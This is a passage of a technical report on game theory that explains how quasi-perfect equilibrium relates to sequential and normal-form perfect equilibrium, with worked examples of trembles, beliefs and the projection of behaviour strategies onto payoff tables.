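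The information is still there just before the limit. When every last action has positive probability, the behaviour strategy follows by division, as $\gamma(h,a)/\gamma(h)$. Suppose R's enabling strategy along a sequence is

$$p_a=\frac1k-\frac1{k^2},\qquad p_b=\frac1{k^2},\qquad p_B=1-\frac1k.$$

After T, R chooses a with probability $1-1/k$, which goes to 1. The vector goes to $(0,0,1)$. We can therefore keep the whole sequence, or take the limit and record the relevant ratios with it.

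Govindan and Wilson do the latter, with a vector they call $\lambda$. For any two last actions $a_m$ and $a_n$, belonging to the same player or to different ones, $\lambda$ contains the relative probability

$$\lambda(a_m,a_n)=\frac{p_m(a_m)}{p_m(a_m)+p_n(a_n)}.$$

In the sequence above, $\lambda(a,b)$ is $1-1/k$, which converges to 1 and so preserves R's choice of a. If another player trembles to M with probability $3/k$ and to N with probability $1/k$, both probabilities converge to 0, but $\lambda(M,N)$ stays at 3/4.

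The limiting ratios between the probabilities of single actions don't always determine the relative likelihood of two nodes, because reaching a node may take several trembles. For example, an information set may have two nodes, the first reached if players 1 and 2 both tremble and the second if player 3 alone does. When players 1 and 2 each tremble with probability $\varepsilon$, the two nodes are equally likely if player 3 trembles with probability $\varepsilon^2$, but the first becomes almost certain as $\varepsilon \to 0$ if player 3 trembles with probability $\varepsilon^3$, given that the information set is reached. In both cases, the ratio of player 3's tremble probability to either of the others' tends to zero, so the limits of the action ratios are identical.

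For this reason $\lambda$ also compares endpoints. Let $p_{-n}(z)$ be the product of the chance probabilities and the other players' factors in the payoff formula, leaving out $n$'s own. For every pair of endpoints $z_0$ and $z_1$ that come after the same information set of player $n$, $\lambda$ includes

$$\lambda_{-n}(z_0,z_1)=\frac{p_{-n}(z_0)}{p_{-n}(z_0)+p_{-n}(z_1)}.$$

If $q$ is the limit of the enabling strategies, the pair $(q,\lambda)$ determines what each player should believe at every information set, including those that play never reaches. (Strictly speaking $q$ is redundant, because it can be worked out from $\lambda$.)

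### Optimal continuations and quasi-perfection

Optimality at an information set $h$ of player $n$ involves only the coordinates of $P_n$ for last actions at $h$ or later, and only strategies that choose all of $n$'s actions leading to $h$ with probability 1. Govindan and Wilson call the resulting set $P_n^1(h)$. For R's second move in van Damme's example, the possible pairs $(p_a,p_b)$ form a triangle that includes $(0,0)$, where R never plays T. The set $P_R^1(h)$ is the edge on which $p_a+p_b=1$. Restricting to this edge means evaluating R's second move as if R had already reached it, however unlikely that was.

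An optimal continuation from $h$ against completely mixed opponents is an $x$ in $P_n^1(h)$ that maximizes

$$U_h(x;p_{-n})=\sum_{z\in Z(h)}p_{-n}(z)\,x(a_n(z))\,u_n(z),$$

where $Z(h)$ is the set of endpoints after $h$. This is a linear function on a polytope, so finding an optimal continuation is a linear programming problem. Dividing by the probability that chance and the others allow play to reach $h$ would turn the sum into an expected payoff at $h$, but it wouldn't change which continuation is best.

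A behaviour profile $b$ is then quasi-perfect if there is a sequence $p^1,p^2,\dots$ of enabling profiles that satisfies three conditions. Every last action has positive probability in each $p^k$, the associated behaviour strategies converge to $b$, and whenever $b_n$ gives positive probability to an action $a$ at $h$, some continuation $x$ that chooses $a$ at $h$ maximizes $U_h(x;p^k_{-n})$ for every $k$. This maximization does not involve player $n$'s own strategy $p_n^k$ or its trembles.

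Testing actions against $(q,\lambda)$ alone, without the sequence, is a weaker requirement than quasi-perfection. The test is well defined because $\lambda$ gives the relative weights of the endpoints after $h$ even when all their probabilities go to zero. In van Damme's example, however, d has no weight relative to c in the limit, so T and B tie and B is optimal against $(q,\lambda)$, although T is better than B everywhere along the sequence.

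Ties like this depend on special payoffs. Govindan and Wilson use $\lambda$ to describe stable sets, which are sets of equilibria that survive small perturbations of the strategies. They do so only for generic payoffs, which are those outside an exceptional set of lower dimension. For an arbitrary game, the exact test for quasi-perfection requires the sequence.

### Nearly optimal actions

Sometimes a proof has to allow actions that are slightly worse than the best one. Given $(q,\lambda)$, write $U_h(x;q,\lambda)$ for $n$'s expected payoff at $h$ from the continuation $x$, using the beliefs that $\lambda$ implies. A last action $a$ is an $\varepsilon$-best reply to $(q,\lambda)$ if, at every information set $h$ of player $n$ on the way to $a$, including the one where $n$ takes it,

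$$\max_{x\in P_n^1(h),\;x(a)=1}U_h(x;q,\lambda)\;\ge\;\max_{x\in P_n^1(h)}U_h(x;q,\lambda)-\varepsilon.$$

When $\varepsilon=0$, this is Govindan and Wilson's definition of an optimal last action. The version with $\varepsilon>0$ fits their later use of the term, in a proof where $\varepsilon$ is a penalty that applies only at endpoints after a particular information set.

For example, suppose R knows only that C has trembled to M or N, with $\lambda(M,N)=3/4$. Action x gives R a payoff of 1 after M and 0 after N, while y gives 0 after M and 2 after N. R's expected payoff is $3/4$ from x and $1/4\times 2=1/2$ from y. So x is optimal, and y is an $\varepsilon$-best reply for any $\varepsilon$ of at least $1/4$. We couldn't have computed these expected payoffs from the vector $q$ alone, since it gives both M and N probability zero.

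The condition covers the whole path to $a$, so an action can be the best choice at its information set and still fail if the player should have avoided that set. Against completely mixed opponents, $a$ satisfies the condition exactly when some complete plan that permits $a$ is a best reply. The condition therefore identifies which last actions a best reply may use. Quasi-perfection also imposes a separate requirement at each information set, including those that a best reply would avoid.

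### Three uses of epsilon

The $\varepsilon$ in an $\varepsilon$-best reply is an amount of payoff, whereas the $\varepsilon$ in an $\varepsilon$-quasi-perfect profile is a cap on the probability of a mistake. The difference can be large. Take the first game of this report, in which C gets 1 by answering B with c, and change C's payoff from d to $-999$. If C answers B with d with probability 0.01, C meets a cap of $\varepsilon=0.01$ on mistakes. The expected loss at that information set is $0.01\times 1000=10$. (Even caps on mistakes vary a little. For payoff tables, Hou and colleagues cap each inferior plan separately, while Govindan and Wilson cap the total probability of all of them. With finitely many plans, both versions have the same limits as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero.)

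Tolerating a small payoff loss, by contrast, lets a player choose a suboptimal action with any probability. In van Damme's example, B is a 0.01-best reply if C errs with probability 0.01, so R may always play it. This remains true as the tolerance shrinks if C's error probability shrinks just as fast, so a definition built on $\varepsilon$-best replies would readmit the equilibrium (B,a;c) that quasi-perfection excludes.

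An $\varepsilon$-equilibrium of a whole game is a profile in which no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching to any other complete strategy. In the first game with its original payoffs, suppose R plays T with probability 0.99 and B with probability 0.01, while C plans (a,d). R gets 0.99 and could get 1. C gets 1.98 and could get 1.99 by planning (a,c). The profile is therefore a 0.01-equilibrium, even though C plans to choose d whenever R plays B, and d then gives C 1 less than c would. C's expected loss is only 0.01 because R rarely plays B. If R played B even less often, the same empty threat would be allowed for an even smaller $\varepsilon$. This is why the definition of an $\varepsilon$-best reply measures the loss at the information set itself.

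### A sequence-form definition from 2026

Realization plans make it possible to define equilibrium refinements without listing complete plans. To do this, Hou and colleagues introduce the maximal payoff of a sequence, the highest expected payoff in the whole game that a player can get while being sure to permit that sequence. In their tree with In and Exit, player 1's payoffs are:

| | Player 2 plays l | Player 2 plays r |
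|---|---|---|
| **Exit** | 0 | 6 |
| **In, then the L answer** | 2 | 1 |
| **In, then the R answer** | 4 | 5 |

If player 2 chooses l and r with equal probability, the maximal payoff is 3 for Exit, 3.5 for "In, then $L_1$", and 2.5 for "In, then $L_2$". It is 4.5 for "In, then $R_1$", because player 1 can also plan $R_2$. Counting only the endpoints at which a sequence finishes would be misleading, because "In, then $R_1$" would contribute just 2, less than Exit's 3, even though it belongs to player 1's best plan.

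Comparing maximal payoffs at a single information set gives the same ranking as van Damme's comparison of actions there, since the player's prospects elsewhere in the tree add the same amount to each. An appendix to the 2026 paper uses this to define an $\varepsilon$-sequence-form quasi-perfect equilibrium. It is a profile of strictly positive realization plans in which, at every information set $h$,

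$$\gamma(h,a)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{whenever some other action at } h \text{ has a higher maximal payoff than } a.$$

The quasi-perfect equilibria are supposed to be the limits as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. The appendix omits the proof that this definition matches van Damme's, and as printed it doesn't match. The inequality bounds the total weight of the sequence, whereas van Damme bounds the probability of the action once the player is at $h$. If the player almost never reaches $h$, every sequence through $h$ already has a tiny weight, so the condition barely restricts what the player does there.

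In a small game that shows the consequence, R chooses Out or In. If R chooses In, C stops or passes, and if C passes, R chooses g or b.

| Path | R's payoff | C's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 2 | 0 |
| In, C stops | 0 | 1 |
| In, C passes, R chooses g | 3 | 2 |
| In, C passes, R chooses b | 1 | 0 |

In a quasi-perfect equilibrium R must plan g, so C must pass, and R plays In. Suppose instead that R gives "In, then b" a weight of 0.01 and "In, then g" a weight of 0.0001, and that C passes with probability 0.01. In is worth at most 0.03 to R, so Out is better. If R plays In, R plans b about 99% of the time, so C is right to stop. Every inferior sequence has weight below 0.02, so the profile satisfies the printed condition with $\varepsilon=0.02$. If we replace each 0.01 with $\delta$ and 0.0001 with $\delta^2$, and let $\delta$ go to zero, the profile converges to one in which R plays Out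 because C would stop.

The printed condition is equivalent to the paper's sequence-form version of normal-form perfect equilibrium, in which each strategy is a best reply, in the payoff table, to completely mixed profiles that converge to the equilibrium. Any sequence that falls short of the best maximal payoff in the game must contain an action that is inferior at its information set. The weight of the sequence up to that action is at most $\varepsilon$, and adding more actions cannot increase it. The two definitions therefore cap the weights of the same sequences.

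The repair is to replace the condition's left-hand inequality with

$$\gamma(h,a)\le\varepsilon\,\gamma(h).$$

In the example, "In, then b" could then have a weight of at most $0.02\times0.0101$, or about 0.0002, so 0.01 is far too large. The paper's next definition, of the stronger concept quasi-proper equilibrium, avoids this problem because it already compares an inferior action's weight with that of a better action at the same information set.

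## How quasi-perfect equilibrium refines sequential equilibrium

Every quasi-perfect equilibrium is also a sequential equilibrium, a concept introduced in *Sequential Equilibria* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982). Both concepts use trembles to determine what players should believe at information sets that play never reaches. In a quasi-perfect equilibrium, players must choose optimally while the other players' trembles are still present, whereas in a sequential equilibrium they have to choose optimally only in the limit, when the trembles are gone.

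### Beliefs as part of the equilibrium

An assessment is a pair $(b,\mu)$. The profile $b$ contains the players' behaviour strategies, and the belief system $\mu$ gives a probability distribution over the nodes in each information set. Suppose player $n$ moves at $h$ and considers a continuation strategy $s$, which is a plan for $h$ and for $n$'s later information sets. Its expected payoff is

$$E_h(s\mid\mu,b_{-n})=\sum_{x\in h}\mu(x\mid h)\sum_{z}\Pr(z\mid x,s,b_{-n})\,u_n(z),$$

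where $z$ runs over the endpoints that come after $x$. The assessment is sequentially rational if, at every information set, the player who moves there can't do better than follow $b$ from then on.

The assessment must also be consistent, which means that some sequence of completely mixed profiles $b^k$ converges to $b$ while the beliefs $\mu^k$ derived from them converge to $\mu$. Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, describe the set of consistent assessments as the closure of the set of completely mixed profiles paired with their beliefs. At information sets reached with positive probability under $b$, consistency means that beliefs follow Bayes' rule. At other information sets, it often allows many different beliefs.

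A small example is van Damme's game of staying out or entering, with two changes. Player 1 chooses Out, M or N in a single move, and one of player 2's payoffs is a parameter, $u$. Out still gives each player a payoff of 2, and player 2 still moves without knowing whether player 1 chose M or N.

| | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| **After M** | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **After N** | 0, 1 | 0, $u$ |

Luo, Qian and Sun (2020), in *The algebraic geometry of perfect and sequential equilibrium*, analyse a game with this structure and also leave one of player 2's payoffs unspecified.

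Set $u=1$ and consider the profile in which player 1 chooses Out and player 2 would choose r. If player 1 trembles to N with probability $1/k$ and to M with probability $1/k^2$, player 2 should assign probability $1/(k+1)$ to M. In the limit, player 2 is certain of N. After N, l and r both give player 2 a payoff of 1, so r is optimal. Player 1 gets 2 from Out and at most 1 from anything else. The profile is therefore a sequential equilibrium.

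This equilibrium isn't quasi-perfect. At every point in the sequence, l gives player 2 a payoff of 1, while r gives 1 minus the probability of M. That probability is positive in every allowed sequence, so l is always better than r. Player 2 must therefore choose l, so player 1 chooses M and gets 3.

(Player 2's belief in N may look strange, since M pays player 1 more than N whatever player 2 does. But neither concept requires costly trembles to be rarer than cheap ones. Proper equilibrium does.)

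### Why every quasi-perfect equilibrium is sequential

Let $b$ be a quasi-perfect equilibrium with supporting sequence $b^k$, and let $\mu^k$ be the beliefs derived from $b^k$. Each $\mu^k$ is a finite list of numbers between 0 and 1, so some subsequence converges to a limit $\mu$. Along that subsequence, $(b^k,\mu^k)$ converges to $(b,\mu)$, so $(b,\mu)$ is consistent.

Sequential rationality follows from a fact about the definition that backward induction has already given us, namely that $b_n$ is an optimal continuation from each of $n$'s information sets against every $b^k_{-n}$. So for every information set $h$ of player $n$, every continuation strategy $s$ and every $k$,

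$$E_h(b_n\mid\mu^k,b^k_{-n})\;\ge\;E_h(s\mid\mu^k,b^k_{-n}).$$

Both sides of the inequality are sums of products of beliefs, action probabilities and fixed payoffs, so they are continuous in $\mu^k$ and $b^k_{-n}$. The inequality therefore still holds for the limits $\mu$ and $b_{-n}$ as $k$ goes to infinity, which is the condition for sequential rationality.

Perfect recall makes $n$'s own earlier actions cancel out of $\mu^k$ and makes the backward induction work. For games without perfect recall, Hillas and Kvasov (2018) argue that the original definitions are the wrong ones. They propose replacements under which quasi-perfect equilibria are again sequential and sequential equilibria are again Nash.

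The proof can't be reversed, because a strict inequality can become an equality in the limit. In the example, l is better than r by $1/(k+1)$, which is positive for every $k$ but tends to zero. Once we replace $\mu^k$ with $\mu$, we can no longer tell which action was better. The tie between T and B in van Damme's example arises in the same way.

### Admissibility at every information set

In the game with $u=1$, the action r is weakly dominated once player 2 has the move, and quasi-perfection excludes such choices in general. A continuation strategy $s'$ weakly dominates $s$ at $h$ if $s'$ does at least as well as $s$ against all strategies of the other players that let play reach $h$, and strictly better against some of them. As with complete strategies, the other players' trembles then make $s$ strictly worse than $s'$, so an optimal continuation never uses $s$. Govindan and Wilson call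 this property conditional admissibility and use quasi-perfection to secure it.

Adding ordinary admissibility to sequential equilibrium would not be enough. In the next game, R first chooses Out or In. If R chooses In, C either stops or chooses M or N. After M or N, R chooses x or y without knowing which one C chose.

| Path | R's payoff | C's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 2 | 0 |
| In, C stops | 0 | 1 |
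| In, M, then x | 3 | 2 |
| In, M, then y | 3 | 0 |
| In, N, then x | 3 | 0 |
| In, N, then y | 0 | 0 |

Suppose R plans to choose Out at the first move and y at the second, and C plans to stop. If C's trembles make M far more likely than N, then in the limit R is certain at the second move that C chose M, and is indifferent between x and y. C is right to stop because R would choose y, and R is right to choose Out because C would stop. So this is a sequential equilibrium.

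Both strategies are also admissible. Stopping is C's best reply to "In, then y". Out is R's best reply to stopping, and including y in R's plan does not make the plan worse, because R never gets to use y after choosing Out.

But x weakly dominates y at R's second information set, so R must plan x in a quasi-perfect equilibrium. C then gets 2 from M and only 1 from stopping, so R chooses In and gets 3. The earlier equilibrium depended on R planning y at an information set that R never expected to reach.

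Quasi-perfect equilibrium requires more than sequential equilibrium and conditional admissibility together. In the earlier betting game, player 1 chose Out because players 2 and 3 would both bet, and their bets required contradictory beliefs about the ratio of M's probability to N's. That profile isn't sequential either, since consistency also requires a common sequence of trembles. A modified game gives player 1 another action, K, with the same payoff to player 1 as M and N. Players 2 and 3 can't distinguish K from M or N, and their bets yield 0 after it. If trembles to K are much more likely than trembles to M or N, both players are certain of K in the limit and indifferent between betting and passing, so the profile becomes sequential. Each bet is conditionally admissible, because player 2's wins after M and player 3's wins after N. But quasi-perfection rules out the profile, because M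 and N have positive probability before the limit, and the two bets still require contradictory ratios there.

### Trembles of infinitesimal probability

Halpern (2008), in *A nonstandard characterization of sequential equilibrium, perfect equilibrium, and proper equilibrium*, replaces the sequence of profiles with a single profile in which trembles have infinitesimal probability. An infinitesimal is a positive number smaller than every positive real number. No real number is infinitesimal, but logicians can construct larger number systems that contain infinitesimals and obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic.

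Let $b'$ be a completely mixed profile in such a system, with each probability in it differing from the one in $b$ by at most an infinitesimal. Since $b'$ gives every action positive probability, it determines beliefs $\mu'$ at every information set. The condition to check, for every player $n$, every information set $h$ of that player and every continuation strategy $s$, is

$$E_h(b_n\mid\mu',b'_{-n})\;\ge\;E_h(s\mid\mu',b'_{-n})-\eta.$$

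The profile $b$ is quasi-perfect exactly when some $b'$ satisfies this condition with $\eta=0$, and it is the strategy part of a sequential equilibrium exactly when some $b'$ satisfies it with an infinitesimal $\eta$. The only difference is that sequential equilibrium allows a player to lose an infinitesimal amount.

In the game with $u=1$, let player 1 tremble to N with probability $\varepsilon$ and to M with probability $\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is infinitesimal. Then l yields a payoff of 1 and r yields $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, so the loss from r is $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. A sequential equilibrium can contain r because this loss is infinitesimal, but a quasi-perfect equilibrium can't because the loss isn't zero. Sequential equilibrium still rules out C's empty threat in the report's first game, because carrying it out would lower C's payoff at the information set by 1, which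 is not infinitesimal.

Perfect and quasi-perfect equilibrium are easy to confuse. Halpern's paper originally gave the version with exact best replies as a characterisation of Selten's perfect equilibrium. Halpern later found that the condition instead characterises quasi-perfect equilibrium, as Halpern and Moses (2018) record in *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality*.

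To see why one profile can replace a sequence, consider the statement "some completely mixed profile within distance $\delta$ of $b$ makes $b_n$ an optimal continuation at every information set of every player $n$". For a fixed tree, we can write this using only arithmetic, comparisons, logical connectives and "for all" or "there exists" applied to numbers. Logicians call such statements first-order. Halpern's larger number systems satisfy exactly the same first-order statements about real numbers as the reals do.

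If $b$ is quasi-perfect, the statement holds for every positive real $\delta$. It therefore holds for every positive $\delta$ in the larger system, and choosing an infinitesimal $\delta$ gives $b'$. Conversely, if $b'$ exists, the statement holds in the larger system for every positive real $\delta$, so it holds in the reals too. Letting $\delta$ shrink to zero gives a sequence that supports $b$.

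Because sequential equilibrium tolerates infinitesimal losses, it makes no difference whether we test whole continuation strategies or one action at a time, or whether players take their own infinitesimal trembles into account. Halpern and Moses prove that if each action loses at most $\varepsilon$, and a player's own trembles change payoffs by at most $\varepsilon'$, then a whole continuation loses at most $d(\varepsilon+\varepsilon')$, where $d$ is the largest number of information sets that one player can meet in a row. Since $d$ is finite, this bound is infinitesimal whenever $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon'$ are. Exact optimality doesn't allow even infinitesimal losses, so ignoring one's own trembles becomes a substantive assumption.

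### When does an infinitesimal matter?

If one continuation is better than another by a positive real amount at the limiting beliefs, infinitesimal changes can't reverse the ranking, so they matter only when continuations tie. Ties are common even when all the payoffs at the endpoints differ, because a player who randomises must be indifferent.

Most ties of that kind are harmless, as the example shows for $u>1$. Suppose player 1 chooses Out and player 2 would mix l and r, with l no more likely than r. Player 2 is indifferent if trembles to M are $u-1$ times as likely as trembles to N. We can keep this ratio fixed as both probabilities go to zero, so player 2 is exactly indifferent all along the sequence and the profile is quasi-perfect. At $u=1$ the required ratio is zero, but the ratio is positive in every completely mixed profile and can only tend to zero.

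| Value of $u$ | Sequential equilibria | Quasi-perfect equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 1** | M, l | M, l |
| **Exactly 1** | M, l; also Out, with l at most as likely as r | M, l |
| **Above 1** | M, l; also Out, with l at most as likely as r | the same profiles |

The two concepts disagree only at $u = 1$. Since r becomes quasi-perfect when $u$ is even slightly above 1, someone who knows player 2's payoff only approximately might well prefer sequential equilibrium here.

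Kreps and Wilson's paper generalizes this by showing that a profile is the strategy part of a sequential equilibrium exactly when it passes Selten's test for perfection with payoffs that may also vary along the sequence, provided they converge to the true ones. In the example, Luo and colleagues let $u=1+2\varepsilon$, with trembles to N having probability $\varepsilon$ and trembles to M having probability $\varepsilon^2$. Before dividing by the probability that player 2 moves, l is worth $\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2$ and r is worth $\varepsilon+2\varepsilon^2$, so r is now optimal throughout the sequence.

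Pimienta and Shen prove the corresponding result for quasi-perfection, that sequential equilibria are the limits of $\varepsilon$-quasi-perfect profiles of nearby games. Their proof adds small amounts to the payoffs at some endpoints to offset the effect of a player's own trembles, and these amounts go to zero along with the trembles.

### Almost all payoffs

As the example suggests, for any fixed tree and chance probabilities, every sequential equilibrium is quasi-perfect for all endpoint payoffs outside a closed set of lower dimension than the space of all payoffs. John Hillas, Timothy Kao and Aaron Schiff proved this in a 2002 manuscript, and Pimienta and Shen later proved it independently by a different route.

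Kreps and Wilson showed that, for almost all payoffs, almost all sequential equilibria are perfect in Selten's sense. Blume and Zame (1989), in *The Algebraic Geometry of Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium*, strengthened this result from almost all sequential equilibria to all of them. Together these results imply that the sequential, perfect and quasi-perfect equilibria of a given tree coincide for almost all payoffs.

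The proof turns on a difference between two ways of taking limits. In the example, write $t$ for the ratio of the probability of M to that of N. Then r is optimal for player 2 exactly when

$$0<t\le u-1.$$

These inequalities describe a wedge in the $(u,t)$ plane with its tip at $(1,0)$. We can approach the tip only by changing $u$ and $t$ together, because the line $u=1$ contains no points of the wedge. At any larger $u$, we can hold $u$ fixed and let $t$ fall to zero. The vertical closure, as Blume and Zame call it, is the set of limits we can reach with payoffs held fixed.

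Pimienta and Shen apply this idea to the set $W$ of triples $(u,\varepsilon,s)$ in which $s$ is an $\varepsilon$-quasi-perfect profile of the game with payoffs $u$, where $u$ now stands for all the payoffs in the tree. A profile $b$ is sequential at $u$ if $(u,0,b)$ is in the closure of $W$, and quasi-perfect if it is in the vertical closure. For an arbitrary set, these closures could differ everywhere. For example, the points $(p/q,1/q)$, with $p/q$ in lowest terms, come arbitrarily close to every point on the horizontal axis, but each vertical line contains at most one of them, so no sequence of them on a vertical line converges to a point on the axis.

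The set $W$ can't behave like that because it is semi-algebraic, meaning it is the solution set of finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities joined by "and" and "or". The definition of an $\varepsilon$-quasi-perfect profile is a first-order statement about real numbers, and every such statement defines a semi-algebraic set by the Tarski–Seidenberg theorem.

Blume and Zame then use a theorem of Robert Hardt's about such sets. After we remove a closed set of lower dimension, the space of payoffs splits into finitely many open pieces. Above each piece, a semi-algebraic set looks like a product, and its slices deform continuously into one another as the payoffs change. A semi-algebraic correspondence with compact values is therefore continuous outside a closed set of lower dimension.

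Pimienta and Shen apply this to the correspondence that sends $u$ to the closure of the slice of $W$ at $u$. Suppose $b$ is a sequential equilibrium at a $u$ where the correspondence is continuous. Then some points $(u^t,\varepsilon^t,s^t)$ of $W$ converge to $(u,0,b)$, and each pair $(\varepsilon^t,s^t)$ belongs to the slice at $u^t$. By continuity, $(0,b)$ is in the closure of the slice at $u$. So some sequence of pairs in that slice converges to $(0,b)$ with the payoffs fixed at $u$, and $b$ is quasi-perfect.

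### Ties that come from the rules

"Almost all payoffs" describes games in which the payoff at each endpoint can vary independently of the others. In many games that people want to study, payoffs can't vary this way. If players care only about who wins, or which candidate takes office, then every path to the same result has the same payoffs. These payoffs lie in a set of lower dimension, and the theorem doesn't establish whether that set avoids the exceptional one. In van Damme's example, T and B tie because both players care only about whether someone picks the good action, not who does. Moving one payoff slightly would break the tie, but then the payoffs would no longer depend only on whether someone picks the good action.

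A result about almost all payoff tables would not solve the problem either. Luo and colleagues quote van Damme's warning that any nontrivial tree produces a nongeneric table. In the report's first game, for example, C's plans (a,c) and (a,d) have the same payoffs when R plays T, whatever numbers we put at the endpoints.

Govindan and Wilson ran into this difficulty in their 2025 paper. They wanted an axiom of backward induction, and sequential equilibrium seemed to them the mildest way to extend that idea to games with hidden moves. Stating the axiom with this weaker concept might seem harmless, because their theorem is about generic games, in which every sequential equilibrium is quasi-perfect.

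But the proof applies the axiom to larger games that contain the original one, with extra strategies or players that leave the original strategic problem unchanged. These additions can create the kind of tie that generic payoffs exclude. In Govindan and Wilson's 2006 proof for two players, for instance, each player gets the option of committing to a particular mixed strategy. The payoffs from that option are averages of payoffs elsewhere in the game, so they can't vary independently. The larger games may therefore have sequential equilibria that are not quasi-perfect, so they wrote quasi-perfection into the axiom itself.

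## From the tree to the normal form: why the projection is a Nash equilibrium

Quasi-perfection is a condition on behaviour at information sets, which a payoff table does not have. To ask whether a quasi-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the table, we first need a rule, called the projection, that turns behaviour in the tree into probabilities over complete plans. The projection of a quasi-perfect equilibrium is always a Nash equilibrium of the table, and it is also trembling-hand perfect there.

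### The projection

Let $b$ be a behaviour profile and let $H_n$ be the set of player $n$'s information sets. For each complete plan $s$, multiply the probabilities that $b_n$ gives to the actions in it:

$$\sigma_n(s)=\prod_{h\in H_n} b_n(s(h)\mid h).$$

Under the mixed strategy $\sigma_n$, player $n$ makes all random draws before the game starts. By Kuhn's theorem, $\sigma_n$ and $b_n$ give each endpoint the same probability, whatever the other players do.

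The second step moves from the full table to the reduced one. If the reduction merges duplicate plans, we add their probabilities. If it also deletes plans that are equivalent to mixtures, we divide each deleted plan's probability among the plans in its mixture, in the same proportions as the mixture. In the example from Kohlberg and Mertens, Y is an even mixture of T and M. A player who uses T, M, Y and B with probabilities 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 therefore projects to T, M and B with probabilities 0.65, 0.25 and 0.1. The player's expected payoff is 0.95 against L and 0.35 against R, both before and after the reduction.

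In van Damme's example, suppose R plays T with probability 0.98 and, after T, plays a with probability 0.98. The products are 0.9604 for (T,a), 0.0196 for (T,b), 0.0196 for (B,a) and 0.0004 for (B,b). The last two plans are duplicates, so they merge into a single plan, B, with probability 0.02. The reduced table is

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| **(T,a)** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **(T,b)** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
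| **B** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Both (T,a;c) and (B,a;c) project to Nash equilibria of this table. The full set of Nash equilibria consists of the profiles in which C plays c and R mixes (T,a) and B in any proportions, and those in which R plays (T,a) and C mixes c and d in any proportions. These form two line segments that meet at (T,a;c), the only point on either segment that is the image of a quasi-perfect equilibrium.

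### From each information set to the whole game

Let $b$ be a quasi-perfect equilibrium with supporting sequence $b^k$. We already know that $b_n$ is an optimal continuation from each of $n$'s information sets against every $b^k_{-n}$. *Quasi-Perfect Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2018) gives van Damme's definition in this form. We still need to show that $b_n$ is a best reply in the game as a whole. This is immediate if $n$ moves at the root, but $n$'s first move may come at one of several information sets, as C's does at one of two in the game where C sees R's choice.

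Call $h$ a first information set if $n$ has not moved before reaching it. Under perfect recall this is true of every node in $h$ or of none. Each endpoint then comes after exactly one first information set, unless $n$ never moves on the way to it. For any strategy $\tau_n$, we can therefore split $n$'s expected payoff as

$$u_n(\tau_n,b^k_{-n})=c^k+\sum_{h\ \text{first}}P^k(h)\,E_h(\tau_n\mid\mu^k,b^k_{-n}).$$

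Here $c^k$ collects the payoffs from paths on which $n$ never moves, and $P^k(h)$ is the probability that chance and the other players bring play to $h$. Player $n$ controls neither, only the continuation payoff $E_h$ at each first information set. Since $b_n$ maximizes each $E_h$, it also maximizes the sum.

For example, suppose R plays B with probability 0.99 and T with probability 0.01 in the first game. With the plan (a,c), C earns $0.01\times2$ from its answer to T and $0.99\times1$ from its answer to B, for a total of 1.01. Changing a to b lowers the first term to 0.01 and leaves the second unchanged. C cannot raise one term by lowering the other.

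Since the projection preserves payoffs, we have shown that for every player $n$, every mixed strategy $\tau_n$ and every $k$,

$$u_n(\sigma_n,\sigma^k_{-n})\;\ge\;u_n(\tau_n,\sigma^k_{-n}),$$

where $\sigma^k$ is the projection of $b^k$. Now let $k$ go to infinity. The probabilities in $\sigma^k$ are products of those in $b^k$, so $\sigma^k$ converges to $\sigma$. Expected payoffs are continuous, and a weak inequality survives the limit, so $u_n(\sigma_n,\sigma_{-n})\ge u_n(\tau_n,\sigma_{-n})$. This is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

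*A Sequence-Form Characterization and Differentiable Path-Following Computation of Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (Hou, Cao and Dang, 2025) proves a version of the middle step in both directions. Against completely mixed opponents, a complete plan is a best reply exactly when it takes an optimal action at every information set it allows. The new direction is that a best reply must take these optimal actions. If a plan takes an inferior action at an information set it allows, the player can switch to a better continuation there and change nothing else. The gain is the improvement at that information set multiplied by the probability of reaching it.

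In the game with In and Exit, suppose player 2 plays l with probability 0.25. Player 1's plan "In, $R_1$, $R_2$" gives an expected payoff of $0.25\times4+0.75\times5=4.75$, while Exit gives 4.5. Changing $R_1$ to $L_1$ lowers the payoff by 2 at an information set that player 1 reaches with probability 0.25, so the plan's expected payoff falls by 0.5, to 4.25.

The equivalence requires nothing at information sets that a plan excludes, so $n$'s own strategy can be a best reply without the conditions that quasi-perfection adds there.

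### What survives before the limit

Before we took the limit, the inequality held at every $k$ against opponents who gave every plan positive probability. Selten's perfection, applied to the table, requires this. A mixed profile $\sigma$ is a normal-form perfect equilibrium if some sequence of completely mixed profiles $\sigma^k$ converges to $\sigma$, with each $\sigma_n$ a best reply to $\sigma^k_{-n}$ for every $k$. The projections of the $b^k$ are completely mixed because a product of positive probabilities is positive. The projection of a quasi-perfect equilibrium is therefore normal-form perfect. Govindan and Wilson call this a partial converse to van Damme's theorem that proper equilibria of a table induce quasi-perfect equilibria in its trees.

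Admissibility follows because a weakly dominated strategy is never a best reply to completely mixed strategies of the opponents. The argument applies to $\sigma_n$ as a whole, so it also rules out mixtures that are weakly dominated even though none of the plans in them is.

Sequential equilibria also project to Nash equilibria, but without this guarantee. In van Damme's example, (B,a;c) is sequential although B is weakly dominated. In the table, d is also weakly dominated, because c gives C a higher payoff than d if R plays B. Of the Nash equilibria on the two line segments, only their common point is normal-form perfect.

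Normal-form perfection has some appeal even to people who doubt backward induction. If players may read an unexpected move as a sign that whoever made it is irrational or has different payoffs from those in the game, then any normal-form perfect equilibrium is self-enforcing, meaning that players who expect it have no reason to depart from it. Hillas and Kohlberg attribute this result to Philip Reny and, separately, to Drew Fudenberg, David Kreps and David Levine. On that view, the normal form already contains everything about credibility that matters. Quasi-perfection is more demanding because it requires players to keep expecting sensible behaviour from someone who has just surprised them.

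### Two players and three

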